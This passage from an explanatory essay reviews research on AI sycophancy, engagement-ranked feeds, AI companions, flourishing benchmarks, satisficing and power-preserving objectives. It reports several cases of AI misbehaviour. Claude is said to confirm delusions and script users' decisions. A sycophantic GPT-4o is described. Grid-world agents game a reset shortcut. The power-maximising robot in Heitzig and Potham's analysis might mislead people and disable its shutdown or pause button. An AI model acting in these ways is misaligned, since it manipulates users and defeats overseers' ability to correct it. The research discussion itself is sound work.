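| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

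Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that put someone's grasp of reality at severe risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

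These percentages are rough. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but always answering "mild" would also be within one level for every case except the severe ones. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could find harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation. All the percentages also come from one company's product, and other chatbots may attract different users or respond to them differently.

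Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was well below average where there were signs that the user had acted against her own values, but above average where she had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings seem useful for detecting harm when people notice it, as when they regret a message, but not when they remain convinced of a conspiracy.

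This pattern does not show that people like being disempowered, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a script may just be pleased to receive one. Still, the pattern helps explain how a reward signal based on thumbs ratings could have pushed GPT-4o in the wrong direction.

The researchers also tested a preference model (or reward model). They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose among them. The rate of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. So the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not show the bias that appears in raw ratings. But it did not correct the problem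 either, and it sometimes passed over a better answer.

Among the conversations that people rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. The model might have changed, or users might have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer plain mistakes, which would have left people fewer ordinary failures to rate and made troubling conversations a larger share of the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues reported no remedy, but they published their rating instructions so that other companies could make the same measurements.

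Their definition leaves out much of what the stagnation argument is about. They do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also would not count the cellist as disempowered if she gave up the cello with accurate beliefs and for her own reasons. Their results therefore concern who makes people's decisions, and do not show whether people attempt less than they used to.

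### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media companies were tuning systems to human reactions long before chatbots became popular. A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, then ranks the posts by a score:

score = Σ weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction

Suppose a feed scores posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A photograph of a friend's new boat has a 40% chance of getting a like from a user named Martin and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5. An insulting post about his town has a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply, so it scores 1.05 and ranks higher. These numbers are invented, but they show how a feed can favour posts people answer over posts they enjoy.

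*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happened on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 the researchers had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

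The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey. Readers were angrier (by 0.27), sadder, more anxious and slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and calmer, since companies test whether their feeds keep users coming back.

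People wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. People's behaviour therefore did not match their stated wishes, at least on politics. Each participant rated both sets of tweets, so this part of the evidence does include a comparison, but it covers only immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues did not check whether the anger lasted, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

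The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had judged. This feed was less angry than Twitter's and left readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A feed that follows people's stated wishes may therefore make them more comfortable partly by hiding those who disagree with them, a small example of pleasing people while limiting what they might discover. However, the simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Given a wider choice, people might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

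Facebook tried to rank posts by something better than attention. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. He cited research linking contact with friends to wellbeing, and expected people to spend less time on the site. But Facebook could not observe whether an exchange was meaningful, so it counted reactions that seemed to indicate this. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30.

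Quarrels also produce long comments. The documents recorded warnings from Facebook's researchers that the new formula rewarded outrage, and complaints from European political parties that they had to post more negative material to reach people. Facebook denied that its ranking was to blame for wider political divisions, but it later weakened parts of the formula and in 2020 stopped giving angry reactions any weight. Facebook's new goal was much closer to wellbeing than time on the site was, but the company still ran into Goodhart's law because it measured that goal by counting reactions.

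### Young people who use AI as a friend

Many young people use AI chatbots for company. Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. A separate survey in 11 countries by the organisation Young Life found a similar proportion of companion users. Most of them found the software easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

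In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI companions could make people lonely, but it could equally be that lonely people are more likely to seek them out. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of them try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 are lonely, or 33%, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users, or 14%. Users would then be more than twice as likely to be lonely, even if the AI had no effect on loneliness.

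Something else may also cause both loneliness and the use of AI companions. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that household finances, safety at home and the relationship with a parent or other caregiver had the strongest links with how young people rated their lives. Those who did well on all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who did badly. A teenager who feels unsafe at home may well be lonely and also prefer to confide in a program. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell these explanations apart. In 14 of the countries they also used non-random online samples, so the true share of companion users may differ.

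The study suggests that AI has not replaced human company for most of this generation. In the typical country, 93% of young people had a close friend they saw in person. In most countries, users of AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low, although nearly half of those in Australia rated it as high, compared with 12% in Poland.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those with the longer break became less lonely and spent more time with other people, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again. Because the length of the break was assigned at random, existing loneliness cannot explain the difference. But the participants used AI mainly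 for practical tasks, and part of the benefit seems to have come from asking other people for help instead. The study is therefore weak evidence about AI companions, though it suggests that an assistant could reduce human contact even if it isn't designed to please its users.

### Effort and curiosity

These cases are good evidence that a signal of approval or attention can stop tracking wellbeing once a company tunes a product to it. They are much weaker evidence for premise 3, that contented people stop striving. Twitter's algorithm made its readers angrier, and GPT-4o encouraged rash decisions, so neither product was producing contentment. No one recorded whether users went on to learn less, start fewer projects or lose interest in unfamiliar things. A company could investigate this by introducing a feature in some regions months before others and tracking what people did in the meantime,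 but much of what matters, such as whether the cellist still practises, happens away from the screen.

Some users say that AI makes them try less. Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed American adults in May 2026 for *Human Purpose in Peril*. Among chatbot users, 51% said they felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% that they were relying too much on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. But users also reported learning new things and making something better than they could have made alone. Feeling lazy also doesn't mean that someone is doing less. For example, she may feel guilty about letting a chatbot write a dull letter, then spend the time she saved playing the cello.

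## Benchmarks and design proposals for AI that supports flourishing

Several research groups want developers to aim at flourishing instead of users' approval or attention. A target that includes health, friendship and purpose as well as pleasure seems harder to meet through flattery, such as praising a cellist until she stops practising. Whether this is true depends on how designers measure flourishing and how strongly the AI optimises for that measure.

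### Measuring flourishing in people

Most of these proposals draw on Tyler VanderWeele, director of the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, who defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. In 2017 he proposed five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that he chose them because nearly everybody wants them and people value each for its own sake. He added financial and material stability because it helps people keep the other five.

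The Global Flourishing Study is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Averaged across countries, happiness and life satisfaction are highest among people who are older, married, retired or well educated, and those who attend religious services more than once a week. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), the study found that some patterns hold widely, such as the importance of social ties, but that trade-offs between domains depend on context. In an invented example, people in one country average 8 out of 10 for financial stability and 5 for meaning, while people in another average 5 and 8. Both countries have the same overall average, so an AI that received only that average could not tell which population lacks money and which lacks purpose.

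VanderWeele's questionnaire relies on people's own answers, which leaves it open to adaptive preferences. It asks whether people are content with their friendships and whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want, so someone can score higher by expecting less of her friends.

None of the six domains directly covers learning, creating things or attempting something difficult. Martin, in his garden, is happy, healthy, secure and on good terms with his neighbours, and he may well say what he does is worthwhile. Only the questions about character might count against him. Other lists would detect more signs of stagnation. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) reports that the psychologist Carol Ryff included personal growth in hers, and that M. E. P. Seligman, the founder of positive psychology, included achievement in his. A designer worried about stagnation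 therefore has to choose the list with that in mind.

### What the Flourishing AI Benchmark tests

Hilliard and colleagues turned VanderWeele's domains into the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test for language models. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, directed the research, and two contributors came from Biblica, a Bible publisher. The benchmark adds a seventh dimension, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards a religious community as one route to flourishing, like work or family, rather than a component of it.

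About 70% of the 1,229 questions have a fixed right answer. Examples include which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer and which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest call for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models acting as experts then judge each reply by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it. A reply gains 2 points for exceptional compassion and 5 for agreeing with at least three-quarters of the principles of its dimension, and it loses 100 for promoting harmful behaviour. Judges for the other dimensions also score the reply if they judge it relevant, so advice on pensions that mentions talking to one's family also counts towards the relationships score.

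The researchers combined the seven dimension scores by taking their geometric mean:

overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

A zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero. The penalty is small for less extreme scores. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models, scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. Its overall score was 72, compared with 73 under an ordinary average. Leaving out faith would have raised the overall score to 78, so the choice of dimensions mattered more than the method of combining them.

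No model reached 90, a threshold that Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. On average, the models scored 81 for finances, 56 for meaning and 35 for faith. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The low faith scores did not come mainly from ignorance. For example, o3 answered 74% of the factual questions about religion correctly, but the judges gave it 43 for its advice on faith and 25 for how it handled faith in answers to other questions. Someone who thinks a good life need not be religious could fairly attribute the low faith scores to a disagreement about what makes a life good rather than a defect in the models.

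Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini answered only 6% of the factual questions on character correctly, while random guessing among the four answers would average 25%. The question format seems a more likely cause than a thorough misunderstanding of right and wrong. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, and the researchers had not yet compared the judges' scores with those of human experts.

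The benchmark measures what models write but not how it affects readers. A cellist might receive an admirable paragraph about perseverance and still not practise. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether the advice helps would require following people over time. They also tested one reply at a time, whereas flattery and dependence build up over many conversations.

Another problem is paternalism. The judges award points if a reply is persuasive, and more if it strongly encourages the user to act in line with the dimension they are judging. They also reward replies that admit uncertainty and respect different values, so a model can score highly without bullying users. But a developer who trained a model on these scores would be teaching it to persuade people to adopt Gloo's idea of a good life.

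### Positive alignment and the user's own good

*Positive Alignment* has sixteen authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It calls most existing safety work "negative alignment" because that work aims to prevent harm, and compares it to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness. The paper considers this work necessary but incomplete. A model can avoid every harm on a list and still give a quick answer instead of one that would teach the user something. Positive alignment would add the aim of helping people to flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues think this might also prevent harms nobody has thought to list, which is plausible but untested.

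Laukkonen and colleagues want users to define flourishing for themselves. One person might choose an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals.

Consent does not fully remove the difficulty. Suppose in January the cellist tells her assistant never to flatter her and to remind her to practise every evening. In June she tells it to stop. The January instruction should perhaps stand if she is only tired, but not if she has changed her mind, and the assistant has to judge which is true. This is the problem Carroll and colleagues found with privileging one version of a person over the others. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist what a user says she wants, but leave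 the question open. Their rule also does little for someone whose wants a machine has already changed, such as Martin, who would describe his garden if an assistant asked him to define his own good.

The technical proposals cover every stage of building a model. Developers would add examples of good relationships and careful moral reasoning to the training data, instead of only filtering out bad material. Later training would use interactions that last for months, and reward models would represent tensions between values, such as honesty and comfort, instead of merging them into one number. The assistant would remember the user's long-term projects so that it could give them more weight than a passing impulse.

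The proposal that bears most directly on stagnation is a measure called scaffolded success. An assistant succeeds by this measure if it helps someone finish a task and builds the skills they need to do the next one alone. The answer-giving assistant in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments would have done badly, because people solved fewer problems once it was taken away. Laukkonen and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so nobody yet knows whether a model trained this way would help people more, or whether people would tolerate it.

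They also write that flourishing lives may include struggle, moral conflict and "sometimes even suffering". A hedonist has good reason to be wary of this. If character and spiritual depth are goods in their own right, an AI could leave someone in avoidable pain because the pain seemed to be making her a deeper person. The Flourishing AI Benchmark includes a question about the role of suffering in deepening spirituality, but Bentham would first ask whether anyone could relieve the suffering.

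Defenders of a longer list can reply that it also includes happiness and health, so suffering always counts against a life. Whether it counts enough depends on how the goods are weighted. The hedonist's complaint is weakest when people choose the hardship, as the cellist does when she accepts sore fingers, and strongest when a machine withholds relief to help someone grow. Jo Cameron feels almost no pain or anxiety but is still active, which is some evidence that people can have many of the other goods with much less suffering.

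### What companies' published principles add

AI companies have started to publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when the company, a developer and a user disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI updated it in December 2025 to tell models to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, runs to about eighty pages. It relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions, and in it Anthropic asks Claude to be genuinely helpful as well as safe.

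Both documents therefore describe a character as well as a set of limits. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work for these companies, like much in them but want them to specify which aspects of wellbeing a model should support and whose ideas of virtue and meaning it should assume. Such details matter for traits like warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew more attached to the warmer chatbots without becoming any less lonely, so an instruction to be warm may increase dependence unless something else limits it.

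The companies' commercial interests may conflict with users' long-term interests. Ruan and colleagues cite the concern that companies, particularly those that sell advertising, profit from keeping people in conversation. OpenAI has promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but how well it can keep that promise depends on how well it measures that satisfaction.

Companies have also asked the public what the principles should be. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, which recruited about a thousand people to draft a set. A model trained on those principles was less biased than before and equally capable. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec, though it rejected some requests, including one for custom political content. These exercises make the choice of values more legitimate, but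 a majority can still be wrong about what is good for someone who disagrees with it. The Chinese government's approach is much more centralised and requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values". Laukkonen and colleagues would prefer many centres of oversight, with communities adapting shared models to their own values.

### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues, two of whom work in VanderWeele's programme at Harvard, want companies and governments to judge AI by how much flourishing it produces for its cost. They score six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing) and add them up with weights that sum to 1. They call the change in this total, divided by the resources spent, the return on flourishing:

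RoF = ΔF / C

Suppose a firm spends €2 million on an AI system for its offices and scores its staff before and after on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 6 | 7 |
| Emotional | 6 | 8 |
| Financial | 5 | 8 |
| Relational | 7 | 6 |
| Spiritual (including meaning and purpose) | 6 | 4 |
| Planetary | 5 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.83 | 6.33 |

The average has risen by 0.5. If similar offices without the system improved by 0.1 over the same period, the system accounts for 0.4 of the rise, a return of 0.2 points per million euros. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If spiritual wellbeing has a weight of a half and the other five share the rest equally, the total falls from 5.9 to 5.4, and the same system counts as harmful.

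Staff in this example are richer and more cheerful but see less point in their work, which is close to what the stagnation argument predicts. Ruan and colleagues would not let the gains offset the loss. They would expand a system only if its return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under reasonable changes to the weights and measures, and no feasible alternative does better. If the firm had set a threshold of 5 for each dimension, the system would fail this test. In their own hypothetical case, an employer whose output rises by 15% has to redesign the work because staff have lost autonomy and meaning.

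Dividing by cost creates another problem, related to premise 2. If the firm instead sent its staff a daily message about how lucky they are, and this raised the average by 0.05 for €50,000, the return would be 1 point per million euros. That is five times the return of the AI system, even though the message might have changed only people's expectations. The thresholds would not rule out the message, because no score would have fallen.

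Ruan and colleagues also propose including flourishing in the objective of AI systems, alongside profit or output, and giving it more weight as machines make goods abundant. But they warn against using their measure as "an autonomous scalar objective" whose maximisation overrides rights and duties. The warning seems right, because a powerful AI would look for every way of raising the measure, while a committee that reviews a pilot once a year puts little pressure on it.

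A longer list offers some protection against Goodhart's law. An optimiser tends to sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, and a trick that raises one measure may lower another. But every item on the list needs its own proxy. Ruan and colleagues point out that more visits to support services could mean worse distress or easier access to help. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can translate human intentions perfectly into a formal objective, so strong optimisation will find whatever gap remains. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, a 2026 paper on objectives for advanced AI, adds that some objectives cannot be traded against each other and should act as constraints, not as terms in a sum. The thresholds do this, but an AI could still learn to keep every score just above its threshold without making anyone's life better.

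### Stopping at good enough

Another approach is to stop maximising. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard description of a satisficing agent, which explores until it finds an option above its aspiration level and then stays with it. If the cellist's AI aimed for a happiness of 7, it would have no reason to prefer the drug that takes her to 9 over the teacher.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning method for agents of this kind. The user gives the agent a range of acceptable results on several measures instead of a measure to maximise. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Many plans usually meet such a target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as avoiding drastic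 actions. The method is guaranteed to find a plan that meets the target if one exists and the agent's model of its world is correct.

This partly answers Bostrom's argument against capped goals, since an agent that needs only an acceptable expected result does not have to keep making sure that it has reached its target. But an expected result is an average, so an even chance of buying no fruit or twenty pieces also gives an expected total of ten. Similarly, an even chance of a happiness of 4 or 10 gives an expected 7. This is one reason Dima and colleagues add safety criteria. Someone also has to choose those criteria well, since a smaller dose of the drug might bring the cellist to exactly 7.

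A cap on the reward may not be enough when the agent learns by trial and error. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each agent earned a reward for finishing and a capped reward for relieving three "needs", which were to explore, pick things up and open doors. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs at once.

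An agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75 in total. On every layout Metoyer checked, at least one route to the goal earned more than that, so abandoning the task was not the best strategy. Even so, agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs and ended up acting almost at random, while agents without it learned the task in 71 of 80. In one set of tests, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run. These agents were still maximisers, although their reward for satisfaction had a limit, and they were far simpler than current AI systems. The experiment therefore doesn't count against Dima and colleagues' planner, but it does show that a shortcut can spoil an agent's training even when the gain from it is limited.

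*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes optimising one main quality of an answer while requiring the others to reach an acceptable level. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimisation. A hedonist may object more basically to any satisficing, because if an AI could safely make people happier than a target score of 7, stopping there would waste happiness. This objection is weaker if one doubts that the measure is accurate at the top of its range.

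### Keeping futures open

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have an AI protect what people are able to do instead of how they feel. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates her chance of reaching it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and limited knowledge. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

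power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching the goal)²

A woman who can reach any one of eight futures with certainty has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If only one future is possible, she has 0 bits. She also has 0 bits if she can choose among four futures but has only a 50% chance of reaching the one she chooses, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over doubtful ones.

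The AI does not try to find out which goals the cellist really has. Her power depends on what she could do if she wanted to, so the AI would gain nothing by talking her out of her ambitions. Teaching her to play well enough to audition would increase her power. This approach removes the incentive behind premise 2 more directly than a longer list of goods does. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham connect the idea to Amartya Sen's view that we should judge how people are doing by what they are capable of, which was also his answer to adaptive preferences.

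When several people are involved, the score protects those with the fewest choices. Leaving aside an adjustment for changes over time, each person who can reliably reach *N* futures contributes −1/*N*. If someone with two options loses one, her contribution falls from −0.5 to −1. Giving unlimited new options to another person who already has two would raise his contribution by at most 0.5, so helping him can never outweigh her loss. The AI also maximises only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham hope that this will limit the damage if their measure has left out something important.

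A test of the idea used a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The mathematical analysis suggests that the robot would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible and avoid offering more options than a person can handle.

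The same analysis found that the robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them achieve more. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good. It might also disable its pause button if it considered itself very useful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find further faults.

It also matters whose power an AI counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence over a grid world shared with a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, for instance because the assistant had put boxes in the way. Heitzig and Potham measure power differently, and their version would include the bystander. But a company that sells personal assistants may prefer an assistant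 that works only for the customer.

One weakness of counting futures is that the total depends on how designers divide up the world. In Heitzig and Potham's grid, every open square was a possible goal. By that measure, unlocking a hundred identical rooms would count as helping a cellist more than unlocking the one room with a cello.

Hedonists will object that someone with many options can still be miserable, and perfectionists will object that people may never use the options they have. An AI of this kind would keep a boatyard within Martin's reach and make sure he could learn the trade, but he might still spend every day in the garden. It would prevent most forced stagnation, in which a machine removes the wish to explore and any way to restore it. It would do less to prevent the gentle version, in which people could do almost anything but prefer not to.
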